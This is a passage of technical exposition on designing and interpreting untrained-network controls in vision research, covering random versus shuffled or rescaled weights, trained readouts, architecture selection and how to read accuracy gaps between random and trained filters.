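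The conclusion follows in a narrow sense. An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. If 95% of trained networks and 90% of untrained ones show X, the odds that a network is trained increase by a factor of only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, when we see X. If only 5% of untrained networks show X, the factor is 19.

An untrained network and a trained one can score equally well for different reasons, so a matching score doesn't show that the trained network's result comes from its architecture. In Chowers and Weiss's experiments, deep networks with frozen random first layers matched fully trained ones, even though the trained first-layer filters were quite different from the random ones. The later layers had evidently adjusted to whichever filters came before them.

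Whether an untrained network has a property can depend on how a study defines that property. For example, whether untrained networks had face units depended on how strict the threshold was. A control should therefore compare the size of an effect in trained and untrained networks, over several random draws of the weights, as well as whether the effect passes a test.

"Untrained" itself can mean several things, and each control answers a different question:

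| Control | What it keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| New random weights at the usual starting scale | Architecture | Everything learned |
| New random weights, rescaled to match the trained layer | Architecture and the size of the weights | Other learned structure |
| Trained weights, shuffled within each layer | Architecture and every learned value | The arrangement of the values |
| Random weights with the learned covariance | Architecture and the favored combinations of inputs | Individual filters |
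| Training on random labels | Architecture, images and training procedure | The link between images and labels |

The choice between shuffling trained weights and drawing new random ones affects what a control tests. For example, a 3×3 edge detector whose rows are all (1, 0, −1) ignores uniform brightness because its weights add up to zero. Shuffling the nine weights within the filter destroys the edge detector but keeps the zero sum. Nine new random weights with the same spread have a sum that is typically about 2.4 above or below zero, so the new filter responds to a blank white patch almost as strongly as the original did to its best edge, where its response was 3. A drop in performance after redrawing the weights could therefore come from losing either the edge detector or the zero sum. Shuffling across a whole layer also changes the sums of individual filters.

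Scale can also make an untrained network look less capable than it is, as it probably did when a deep random VGG at first failed to produce textures. If an untrained network lacks a property, a rescaled control can show whether the failure was only numerical. Training only the scales and shifts of normalization layers can make a random network fairly accurate, so a control that keeps their trained values is not fully untrained.

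Most recognition controls also include a trained readout. On Caltech-101, the readout of the two-stage random network had 413,696 learned weights (4,096 inputs times 101 outputs) for about 3,000 images. As with the regressions on brain responses, only accuracy on new images counts as evidence. Width adds capacity in the same way, so a wide random network can match a narrow trained one. A fair comparison uses the same width and readout for both.

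People choose architectures by testing them on images. Picking the best of Pinto and Cox's 6,917 random three-layer networks takes less than 13 bits of information, or at most 13 yes-or-no answers, but it can add tens of points to the score. The standard U-Net in Levine and Weiss's experiment likewise used the usual settings for generating faces, and networks with similar settings did worse. An untrained control removes the learned weights, but its architecture still reflects what designers learned from earlier experiments.

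### Reading three scores

Suppose a network classifies images into 100 categories. It scores 53% with random filters and a trained readout, and 55% with trained filters. The same kind of readout scores 30% on raw pixels.

A linear readout scores 23 points higher on the outputs of random filters than on pixels, so the untrained layers make the categories easier to separate linearly. This comparison does not isolate the effect of convolution, because the random network also adds nonlinearities and may give the readout more features. A random network with a different filter at each position, like the one Saxe and colleagues used, would separate the effect of weight sharing.

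The 2-point gap between random and trained filters measures the gain from training on this dataset, with this architecture and readout. With 1,000 test images, each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a gap of 2 could easily be chance. With 10,000, the standard error is 0.5 and the gap is probably real for these two networks, though other random starts could give a different gap. More training images could also widen it. The gap was about 2 points in Jarrett and colleagues' original Caltech-101 experiment but 23 points in their 2011 follow-up on CIFAR-10, which used somewhat different networks.

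The 25-point gap between pixels and the trained network is the figure most likely to mislead. Reported alone, it looks like the gain from learning, but 23 of those points were available without training the filters.

The contributions of architecture and training can overlap, so no single percentage, such as 23/25 or 92% for architecture, describes either one's share of the improvement. Suppose a fully connected network scores 31% with random weights and 50% after training. Convolution would then add 22 points to untrained networks but only 5 to trained ones, while training would add 19 points without convolution and 2 with it.

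Two networks with similar accuracy could still behave differently. If one scores 53% and the other 55%, both might be right on as many as 53% of the images or as few as 8%. Comparing their answers image by image would show the actual overlap. Testing both on altered images, for instance with the texture changed but the outlines intact, could show whether they depend on the same features.
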